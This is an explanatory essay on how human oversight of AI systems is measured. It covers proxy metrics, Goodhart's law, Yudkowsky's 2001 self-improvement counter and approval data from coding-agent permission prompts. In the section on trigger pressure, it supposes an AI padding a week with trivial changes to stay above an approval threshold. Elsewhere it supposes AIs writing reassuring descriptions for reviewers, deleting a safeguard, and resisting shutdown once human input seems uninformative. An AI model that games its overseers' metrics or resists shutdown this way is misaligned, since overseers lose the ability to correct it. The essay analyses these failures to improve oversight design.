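# Measuring human guidance of AI: proxy metrics, Goodhart's law and automatic safety triggers

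## Proxy measures, Goodhart's law and automatic safety triggers

An automatic safety trigger is a rule that slows, stops or restricts an AI system when a measured quantity crosses a set value. Such rules address the worry that an AI system's ability or output may grow faster than people can follow what it does. The idea goes back at least to a 2001 design that would have slowed an AI when its growth outpaced human guidance. Versions of it appear in 2026 advice to organisations that run AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions of their own, such as editing code.

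In an invented case, a company lets an AI system write changes to its software, and a team of five engineers must approve each change before it takes effect. Management adds a rule: if the engineers approve fewer than 90% of a week's proposed changes, the AI stops until they catch up. In the first month the AI proposes 500 changes a week and the engineers approve 480, or 96%. A year later it proposes 5,000 and they approve 4,900, or 98%. The rule never stops the AI. But five people working 40 hours each have a total of 12,000 minutes a week, so the time available per change has dropped from 24 minutes to 2.4.

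The company's target is the engineers' ability to understand what the AI is doing and correct it. The approval rate is a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for the target. The trigger acts on the proxy because nobody has a way to measure the target. The proxy rose by two points while the target very probably got worse.

Real proposals are more careful than this but similar in kind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an organisation set the maximum review load each reviewer can sustain, for each risk level and time period. If the load exceeds that limit, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. It also lists six quantities to track: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, review time per item, the share of items escalated, the share overruled, and the share of deliberately planted errors that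 reviewers catch.

### What an approval log leaves out

Human guidance means people observing an AI system, judging what they see and correcting the system. It is hard to measure because most of its value goes unrecorded. An approval was useful if the engineer understood the change, would have noticed any error and could have altered the outcome, but the log records only a name, a time and a click.

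*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the overseer knows that the risk is imminent and which action would help), self-control (the overseer can carry the action out) and fitting intentions (the overseer wants to). An approval log is at best evidence of the first condition, since it shows that a reject button existed. It is almost no evidence of the second, which fails when the time drops from 24 minutes to 2.4.

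The stage at which a person reviews the AI's work also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a single command. Two companies could log the same number of approvals even if one shows its reviewers the code and the other shows them a paragraph about it. The paper recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery afterwards, not "merely the presence of an approval widget".

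Counting corrections instead of approvals captures only the errors that somebody caught, so a week with no corrections could mean that the AI is sound or that the team is inattentive. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, retell a medical case with the same flaw. Researchers searched patient records for factors that predicted a future stroke, and the strongest predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. A stroke appeared in the records only if the patient had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

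*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by its outcomes, describing effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". That is a sensible target but a poor input for a trigger, because prevented harms go unrecorded and serious ones are recorded too late for the trigger to prevent them. A better input is a seeded test, in which someone plants a known problem among ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes one for the most consequential decisions, measuring the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that staff override. This is still a proxy, since planted flaws may not resemble real ones, but a reviewer can't score well on it by approving everything.

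### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the general problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

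Goodhart's own later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the remark as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deep analysis. It concedes that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have weakened some relationships anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the very measures the central banks had chosen, a pattern that economic turmoil alone would not obviously produce.

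Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion earlier and independently. In Campbell's best-known wording, from 1976, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count was protected by far more elaborate precautions. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power and so attracted constant efforts to corrupt them, while hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

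Campbell's version of Goodhart's law adds that targeting a measure can make the work worse, as well as making the measure less reliable. Engineers who learn to keep an approval rate up may become worse reviewers than they were before the rate was tracked.

The best-known phrasing of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the audit of British universities. By "target", Strathern means a figure that people must reach, which in the software company is the 90% approval rate. "Target" can also mean what the company cares about, which is the engineers' understanding.

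### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy and a goal diverge. In its model, a regulator cannot observe the goal G, so it observes a proxy M instead and permits only those states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. A rule that lets an AI run only while approvals stay at or above 90% is an automatic trigger of this kind.

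**Regressional.** Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose an auditor gives each week's reviewing a score S, which is the true quality Q plus an independent error E. Both Q and E have mean 0 and variance 1, so 0 is an ordinary week. One week scores 2. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplied half of it, and the expected quality is 1. If both are normally distributed, the general formula is

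E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

which gives 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. With an error variance of 3, the same score would imply a quality of only 0.5. There is also spread around the estimate. In the equal-variance case the remaining standard deviation is about 0.71, which leaves roughly an 8% chance that a week with a score of 2 was in truth below average.

This is the mildest of the four. To correct for it, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score back towards typical values, as the formula above does. A manager who wants an expected quality of 2 would then demand a score of 4. A second auditor with independent errors also helps. If both give a 2, the expected quality rises to 4/3. If both auditors worked from the same AI-written summary, their errors would largely coincide and the second score would add little. The correction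 also depends on knowing how large the errors are and how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error distribution has thick enough tails, the highest scores can go with lower quality.

In **extremal** Goodhart, a relationship that held over the ordinary range may fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the software company, the approval rate may have been a fair guide at 500 changes a week, when an engineer who approved something had usually read it. At 5,000 a week, the same rate is no longer evidence that engineers usually read what they approve. Demski and Garrabrant find this especially alarming because the shift can be sharp, with little or no warning at lower levels.

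In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, a measure correlates with its target, but raising the measure doesn't raise the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of an AI's answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Review comments could easily work the same way. Engineers who understand a change have more to write about it, so long comments correlate with understanding. If a manager notices this and requires fifty words per approval, comment length will depend on the requirement instead of on what the engineer understood. This can happen even if nobody is dishonest and the original correlation was real.

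**Adversarial.** Other parties with goals of their own act on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two situations. In the first, an agent already wants something different and chooses its behaviour after seeing which measure the regulator uses. An example is an AI system that wants its changes to go through and writes descriptions that make reviewers comfortable. In the second, the regulator creates the problem by attaching a reward to the measure, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Tying reviewers' bonuses to approvals creates the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this mechanism aside on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a measure strategically. It said that later systems might well do so, and cautioned against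 extrapolating its results to them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the scheme, objects that the regressional case hardly seems to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. Both objections have some force. In the regressional case nothing collapses, since the auditor's score was equally noisy before anyone acted on it. The "adversarial" heading covers a tired engineer, an ambitious manager and a scheming AI, who call for quite different precautions. For someone designing a trigger, the useful distinction may be between errors that were there all along and errors that the rule itself causes, because past data can reveal only the former.

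Demski and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The adversarial one is especially hard to see early, because an adversary has reason to hold off until testing is over. So a company that tries out its approval rule for a month, without letting the rule stop anything, will learn little beyond how noisy the approval rate is.

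### How a trigger puts pressure on its own measure

None of this requires anyone to train an AI on the approval rate. It is enough that something people want depends on the number.

The engineers want to keep working. Under the 90% rule, a rejected change counts the same as an unread one, so an engineer who rejects a bad change brings the stoppage closer. The company wants to ship its product and will notice which teams keep the AI running. Even the people responsible for the rule have a reason to enforce it leniently. Goodhart observes that authorities who set a target like to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it.

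Such pressure led even mostly well-meaning people to game a target in English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government limited waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on a case study by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency room, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, and put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, the figure was 69%. Patients may misremember their waits, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gap. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers pressed staff to sell each customer more products, which led to 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers had not agreed to.

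A trigger concentrates this pressure around its threshold. People have much more reason to manipulate the approval rate when it is 91% and a release is due than when it is 97%. Bevan and Hood call the crowding of results around the required figure a threshold effect. In a safety rule, this effect distorts the approval rate where accuracy matters most, because a rate near the threshold is the sign of trouble that the rule is meant to catch.

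A capable AI system might add to the pressure. It could find the 90% threshold in the company's documentation, or infer it from the weeks in which it had to stop. If its task is to get changes accepted, it has a reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose that in some week the engineers have approved 400 of 500 changes, or 80%, which is below the threshold. The AI then submits 500 trivial changes, such as spelling corrections in comments, and the engineers approve them all. The total is now 900 of 1,000, exactly 90%, and the AI keeps running, even though the engineers still haven't approved the other 100 changes. An engineer with a deadline could do the same thing, and neither would have to break a rule or lie.

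*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* bases the threshold on workload instead of approvals, which prevents that trick because extra trivial changes increase the load. But someone has to decide how much work a reviewer can sustain, and the obvious evidence is how much reviewers have handled in the past. Reviewers who approve changes without reading them would raise their measured capacity, and therefore the permitted load. Thomas and Uminsky quote a saying about a similar problem for Soviet factory directors, that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%", because next year's plan would start from this year's result.

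Thomas and Uminsky advise using several measures together with qualitative accounts, because several measures are harder to game at once. Manheim and Garrabrant are less hopeful, and note that multiple metrics follow similar dynamics. How much a second or third measure helps depends on what changes it. If a reviewer starts approving everything unread, items wait less time in the queue and approvals per hour rise, which both look like improvements. Overrulings and escalations fall, as they would if the AI had improved. Time per item also falls, but the reviewer can hide this by keeping each item open longer. Of the six quantities in the 2026 list, the share of planted errors caught is the hardest for that reviewer to keep up without reading, as long as neither the reviewer nor the AI can tell which errors were planted.

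## The 2001 proposal to slow an AI when its growth outran guidance

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a near-book-length plan for building an AI that would benefit people and not harm them. The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in June 2001. The plan includes a safeguard called "controlled ascent", under which an AI that was improving itself faster than its programmers could guide it would slow down and wait for them. Yudkowsky summarized this as "Slow down and ask for directions." The proposal gives thresholds and reasons but no test results, because no AI of the kind he had in mind existed.

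### Why takeoff could come before the safety work

The proposal assumes a "seed AI", which can understand its own source code, rewrite it to become more capable, and use the added capability to rewrite it again. A "hard takeoff" is a runaway version of this process. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) describes a roughly human-level AI that turns some of its attention to its own code, and whose intelligence should then, in theory, grow exponentially. People who found this plausible guessed that it would take anywhere from minutes to years. Goertzel adds that nobody could estimate the exponent or rule out an unforeseen limit.

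Yudkowsky worried that an AI could take off before the work on its goals was finished. He thought a takeoff would become possible once the AI had enough computing power and was good enough at rewriting its own code, and neither condition depends on how much work anyone has done on its goals. Slow progress in AI research would make the problem worse, because more computing power would be available by the time somebody built such an AI. A takeoff could then begin at a lower level of intelligence and go faster.

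Yudkowsky's example of a project with no protection was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised and revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought the risk had been tiny, but it disturbed him that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered it, whereas physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

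Controlled ascent was meant as a temporary delay "while the Friendship programmers catch up". These programmers work on the AI's goals, and how much catching up they would have to do depended on the project. Yudkowsky advised companies to put in the 10% of goal content that did 90% of the job, but admitted that this would leave a company with "a lot of work to do" if it suddenly found itself in a takeoff. He didn't think any AI, well-meaning or not, would accept a permanent delay, and said that even a temporary one would make him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous".

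### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky regarded the safeguard as ordinary programming for a simple AI. His imaginary example is RSIS, a "recursively self-improving system" built roughly like Eurisko. One module counts improvements, which can be new heuristics, better versions of old ones, successful changes to parameters, or discoveries. The system averages 1,000 a day. In the simplest version, a second module pages the programmers, saves the system and shuts it down if 50,000 improvements occur within 24 hours. It checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour and the check takes almost no computation.

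Yudkowsky then describes a more general version, which counts improvements since the programmers last validated the system. A programmer does this by pressing a switch, which might validate everything up to half an hour earlier. If the programmers press it at the end of each working day, RSIS never comes near the limit at its normal pace. They can also go away for two weeks, since at 1,000 improvements a day, 14,000 would accumulate, enough for an early alert but far too few for a halt.

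Yudkowsky considered shutting the system down at 50,000 "an overly extreme response, verging on the adversarial", so he replaced it with a series of steps. The times below show how long it would take to reach each step if nobody pressed the switch and the pace stayed constant.

| Unvalidated improvements | Response | At 1,000 a day | At 10,000 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Early alert to the programmers | 10 days | 1 hour |
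| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself but keeps running | 50 days | 5 hours |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down | 51 days | 5 hours 6 minutes |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down | 51 days 1 hour | 5 hours 6 minutes 18 seconds |

The last two steps matter only if improvements continue despite the halt. Yudkowsky allowed an extra 1,000 because some automatic learning might go on after the AI stopped trying to improve itself. The emergency code at 51,050 belongs to a version for AIs of middling ability, in which the AI itself holds the halt and the first shutdown as goals. He preferred a halt to a shutdown partly because a running AI can help with the remaining work. After a shutdown, the programmers would have to do a great deal without it before they could safely restart it.

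He expected almost every alert to be a false alarm about takeoff, but still thought the alerts worthwhile because even a steep climb that soon levelled off ought to happen with people present instead of at 3 a.m. The thresholds allow quite a steep climb, though. If the programmers validate at six in the evening and come back at nine the next morning, the AI can work all night at nearly 80 times its normal pace without triggering the halt. An alert would go out at about 15 times the normal pace, so the safeguard depends largely on somebody answering a pager at night.

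### Two metrics, held as a goal

A counter in ordinary code works only while the AI can't interfere with it. Yudkowsky imagined a more mature AI noticing that something had switched it off for eight hours and wondering whether that was a fault. "Beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative," he wrote, meaning that the AI's own goals must give it a reason to stop.

In his design the AI has one top-level goal, Friendliness, his word for benefiting people and not harming them. Anything else is desirable only if the AI predicts that it will lead to Friendliness. Self-improvement is desirable because the programmers have told the AI that it leads to Friendliness. Under controlled ascent, they also tell it that too much self-improvement "without external guidance" may not lead to Friendliness and may even lead away from it.

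The AI keeps metrics of its own growth and of external guidance. When growth gets "out of phase" with guidance, the AI predicts that further improvements will raise the chance of a bad outcome more than that of a good one. In Yudkowsky's sample figures, the desirability of further growth then drops from +1,000 to −100, and the AI stops whatever serves only its long-term growth and calls the programmers. If the growth metric still reaches 51,000, desirability falls to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until the programmers arrive. The lower desirability applies only to further improvements, so the AI has no reason to undo earlier ones and, as Yudkowsky put it, "revert to infancy".

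The gap between −100 and −10,000 matters for actions with more than one purpose. Suppose repairing a slow memory routine would count as an improvement and also be worth 300 to the AI's current task. If the values simply add, the repair is worth 1,300 before the first limit, 200 after it and −9,700 after the second. The AI would still make the repair at 50,500 improvements, but not at 51,500. This fits Yudkowsky's instruction that at the first limit the AI should stop only actions that are "solely" steps towards growth.

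The most ambitious version of the guidance metric measures much more than whether programmers are present. Yudkowsky describes an AI with a detailed model of how programmers observe it and respond to what they see. Such an AI could notice that improvements were accumulating where nobody had looked, and tell the programmers. That would come fairly close to measuring the target. But the AI would already need to understand human oversight rather well, and the safeguard has to work before then.

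For the earlier stage, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that can't understand guidance in any detail should fall back on assuming that the programmers pressed a button meaning "We've been watching and you still looked OK" as of half an hour ago.

### What the button can record

The growth metric is a running count of improvements, while the fallback guidance metric is the time someone last pressed a button. One press clears every improvement up to half an hour earlier, regardless of how many there were or how closely anyone looked at them.

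On a normal day, a programmer who spends eight hours reviewing 1,000 improvements has 28.8 seconds for each. Yudkowsky also describes a day on which 10,000 improvements go by every hour. The programmers are "watching interestedly but see no reason to slow down", and they validate repeatedly so that RSIS can keep running at full speed. A programmer who watches without a break now has 0.36 seconds for each improvement, 80 times less than before, and the button records the same thing in both cases. To get back to 28.8 seconds, the project would need 80 programmers watching different improvements at once.

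The programmers could watch test results or check a sample instead of looking at every improvement. One programmer spending 28.8 seconds on each sampled improvement could check 125 an hour. If 1% of all the improvements shared some fault, and the programmer always recognised it (a generous assumption), the chance of finding at least one example in an hour would be 1 − 0.99^125, or about 72%. If only one of the 10,000 improvements was harmful, the chance of sampling it in that hour would be 1.25%.

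A programmer who samples the changes can reasonably say that nothing seems to be going wrong on a large scale, but can say very little about rare changes. In a system that rewrites itself, a rare change may be the one that matters, for instance if it alters how the AI judges later changes. Pressing the button doesn't show whether the programmer checked everything, checked only for widespread faults, or just glanced at the screen.

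At 10,000 improvements an hour, the simple version of the counter, with its limit of 50,000 in 24 hours, stops the AI after five hours even if somebody keeps pressing the button. The validated version never stops it if somebody presses the button at least every four and a half hours, since each press leaves only the last half hour's 5,000 improvements unvalidated. However, an AI making 2,000 improvements an hour produces 48,000 a day, so it could run unwatched forever under the simple version, while the validated version would halt it after 25 hours. Yudkowsky presents the validated version as the more general one, but in moving to it he gave up a limit that didn't depend on the measure of guidance.

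The half-hour lag does limit the AI's speed, perhaps by accident. At 100,000 improvements an hour, the most recent half hour contains 50,000, which no press can clear, so the AI halts even if the programmers want it to continue. But that rate is 2,400 times the normal pace, and at any slower rate the programmers can keep the AI running by pressing more often.

This can happen without anyone cheating. The programmers were watching, and the AI looked fine to them. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A button press may be decent evidence of review at 1,000 improvements a day, but it cannot be equally good evidence at 10,000 an hour. The people who press the button also want the system to keep running, as with the engineers and their 90% approval rule.

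The button also doesn't measure whether the delay has served its purpose. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to wait so that work on its goals could catch up, but pressing the button means only that the AI looked all right. He hoped the programmers would use a halt to bring "Friendship progress back into sync with progress in the AI", but the rule doesn't require this, so a programmer can end the halt without having worked on the AI's goals at all.

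### The gaps Yudkowsky admitted, and his defence

Yudkowsky pointed out several weaknesses himself. A count of improved heuristics adds one for a changed parameter and one for a major discovery, so it would miss a takeoff in which the AI made much better discoveries at its usual rate. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Yudkowsky thought that a threshold of fifty normal days' growth would "probably" come early enough, but he gave no evidence for the figure, and likely none was available in 2001.

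He also mentioned "invisible" and "obscure" improvements that accumulate unnoticed. His remedy was for the AI with a detailed model of its programmers to point them out. The more primitive AI that needs the button probably couldn't do that, so the remedy is missing where the measure of guidance is crudest.

An AI might also delete the safeguard, "perhaps innocently thinking that it was a bug", because until someone explains the counter to the AI, it is undocumented code that fits badly with everything around it. Yudkowsky's answer was to trigger the halt early, before the AI could rewrite all of its code, so that the programmers could add an explanation of the counter before restarting the AI.

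Goertzel doubted that explanations would be enough, because an AI that rewrites itself extensively might also rewrite the moral rules its programmers built in. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with Friendliness as its top goal would change itself only in ways that made it more Friendly. Goertzel judged the chance of this going wrong to be "extremely high", thought Yudkowsky considered it fairly low, and said that no existing theory could settle the matter. His criticism was of the whole goal system, not controlled ascent in particular. But it applies to controlled ascent too, because the goal of stopping at 50,000 depends entirely on the goal of Friendliness and would be lost with it.

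Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard" but defended it because it needed no new research and, he thought, gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. He wanted every self-improving system to have one, whether or not its makers were aiming at general intelligence. He argued that the counter, combined with a Friendliness goal that the AI treated as open to correction, would give a project "a nonzero chance" of getting through a takeoff safely, even if the takeoff came the next day.

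This is a good defence for an AI that nobody is watching. If no one has pressed the button for a fortnight, there has been no guidance, and the counter will stop the AI if it grows too much. The defence is weaker when people are pressing the button. A simple safeguard is better than none only if people don't take more risks because they have it. Without the counter, a nervous team might stop the AI at 3,000 improvements an hour. The counter makes things worse if the same team lets the AI run at 10,000 because the validations are up to date.

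### The Bayesian Boundary

Yudkowsky thought that even perfect review would eventually stop working as a signal. The AI in his design treats what programmers say and do as evidence about what is Friendly, and evidence is informative only to the extent that it was unpredictable. An event to which the AI gave probability p carries −log₂(p) bits of information, so a press that the AI considered 50% likely carries one bit, and a press that it considered 99.9% likely carries about 0.0014 bits.

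The "Bayesian Boundary" is the point at which the AI can anticipate everything its programmers would tell it, so their instructions add almost nothing to what it already knows. To reach it, the AI must understand people well enough to follow the few hundred or few thousand interacting parts in a high-level description of a human mind, which doesn't require omniscience. Yudkowsky thought that past the boundary the AI should act on what the programmers would have said for valid reasons, whether or not they said it. A controlled ascent is possible only before the boundary, and he expected nearly all of the AI's built-in precautions to have broken down by the time it reached superintelligence.

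He called this "not cause for alarm", because those precautions were meant to make up for mistakes that a superintelligence would no longer make. An AI might conclude too soon that it had crossed the boundary, so he suggested an instruction to "wait and be sure". He also suggested telling the AI that human guidance is too uncertain a process for a simulation to replace.

The button presses may stop providing much information far sooner than this. If a team presses the button at six o'clock on 999 working days out of 1,000, a simple program could learn to predict the press, and each press would carry that same 0.0014 bits. A refusal on the remaining day would carry about 10 bits. A programmer's detailed explanation of what is wrong with a heuristic could carry far more than either. A long unbroken run of validations is therefore nearly the least informative record of guidance a team could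 produce, even though each press fully resets the counter.

Yudkowsky's institute was later much more pessimistic about a related problem. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an informal account of the institute's argument against a plan from Stuart Russell's research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Under that plan, an AI tries to satisfy human preferences without being sure what they are. It would seem to have good reason to let people switch it off, since they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by watching people until it had learned all it could, and then it would have no more reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even while it is still unsure of those preferences.

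If what the AI finally learns is correct, little is lost when people's input stops mattering, which is roughly what Yudkowsky assumed in 2001. If what it learns is subtly wrong, its prediction of what its programmers would approve is also a proxy, and by then their actual objections no longer change its conclusions.

### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's later view

The Singularity Institute also issued a shorter set of guidelines based on the same work. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained that the guidelines lacked "rigorous standards" for their most important terms. He listed "changes to supergoal content" (a supergoal is the AI's top-level goal), "valid", "good", "programmers' intentions" and "mistaken", and said the guidelines left programmers or the AI itself to decide what these meant. He expected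 wealthy organisations to build the most powerful AIs and to define such terms to suit themselves. He called for government regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

All of these terms come from recommendations about how an AI learns its goals, and Hibbard did not discuss controlled ascent, but the complaint also applies fairly well to "external guidance". Yudkowsky says what the AI should do when guidance falls behind, but not how much a programmer must look at or understand before pressing the button. A company in a hurry could choose whatever standard kept the AI running.

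Yudkowsky was equally critical of other people's measures. Hibbard wanted AIs to learn to promote human happiness, as shown in faces, voices and body language. According to Hibbard's mailing-list message of 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky replied that an AI could satisfy this measure with a euphoria drug or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The measure would "appear to work" while the AI was too weak to do such things. The validation button arguably has a similar weakness, since an AI that is still too weak to shape what its programmers see will give them no sign that it might do so later.

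The 2001 design partly answers that worry. Pressing the button changes the value of further growth from −100 back to +1,000, so an AI that valued growth for its own sake would have an obvious motive to get the button pressed. Yudkowsky's AI values growth only as a means to Friendliness, and should see no benefit in a press from someone who hadn't understood what it was doing. But this makes the button safe only if the AI's goals are already about right, and the button was included because they might not be.

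*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the earlier account of what Friendliness meant. The AI would now try to work out what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) credited the new theory with dropping undefined terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", though most of the older objections remained.

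The 2004 theory also has a rule for stopping, with a different trigger. When the AI finds people's wishes too unpredictable or contradictory to work out, it leaves the problem alone and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. This rule avoids counting button presses but requires the AI to measure its own confusion, using quantities that Yudkowsky described as "ad hoc".

Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work in general terms. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum discussion from about ten years after the design came out, one participant mentions that Yudkowsky insists it is obsolete, but says a few people at the institute still found important points in it that nobody had made elsewhere. Neither source singles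 out the counter, which may have been among the more durable parts because it is so simple.

In his 2008 blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that his 2001 self failed to say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, and had argued for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He concluded that the only safe policy would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Controlled ascent instead lets the AI proceed until something suggests that it should stop, and allows 50,000 improvements that nobody has looked at. Under the 2008 standard, that allowance would be zero, and a programmer could not justify pressing the button just because they had seen no reason to slow down.

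## Permission prompts: what an approval count shows about review

Programmers who use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on their computers, may press something like Yudkowsky's validation button dozens of times a day. Before taking an action that could have side effects, the agent displays it and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The agent can read files in the project without approval.

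On paper, permission prompts give a much better record of guidance than the 2001 button, because each prompt covers a single action and appears before it, when the user can still stop it. A company that kept the log could show an auditor that a named person had approved every risky command, but not that the person had read any of them.

Even a user who reads a prompt carefully may not have enough information to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, with less information than other kinds of approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and users'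 files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them.

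That may well be right, but the approval rate can't show it. Let b be the share of proposed actions that the user ought to reject, d the detection rate (the share of those that the user does reject) and f the false alarm rate (the share of sound actions that the user rejects anyway). Then

rejection rate = b × d + (1 − b) × f.

If users never reject a sound action (f = 0), a 3% rejection rate could mean that 3% of the agent's proposals are bad and users catch all of them, or that 22% are bad and users catch fewer than one in seven. The rate could also be 3% if none of the proposals are bad (b = 0) and users reject 3% of the sound ones (f = 3%). The fall from 7% to 3% is just as ambiguous, because Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have read less, or both.

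The approval rate is even less informative when bad actions are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a reviewer who never reads approves 100%. Ordinary rejections, such as those of harmless but unnecessary commands, would easily hide that difference of 0.1 percentage points.

Anthropic contrasts approvals of single commands with users' responses to the plans Claude can present before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans. So they don't approve everything Claude shows them, and the contrast is some evidence that they look at single commands less closely. But users also have more reasons to reject a plan, because it is a draft and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. The 39% therefore doesn't show that the same users would notice a dangerous step in a plan they otherwise liked.

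The approval rate also covers only the prompts that users still see, so it leaves out anyone who gives up on reviewing and turns the prompts off. A user can also click "don't ask again" or write a rule that allows certain commands in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience.

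Users differ in how carefully they say they review permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

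Some of this inattention is reasonable. In the same survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do little damage. Approving without thinking may be sensible there but a serious lapse on a live database, and the log records both as a click.

### One planted command per session

Anthropic's August article also describes a seeded test, which measures the detection rate directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

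The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 independent trials, or 13.6%. The 95% interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance doesn't explain the low figure. Detection also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, checks each action. This check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and its performance did not fall in longer sessions. The company also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed.

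| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

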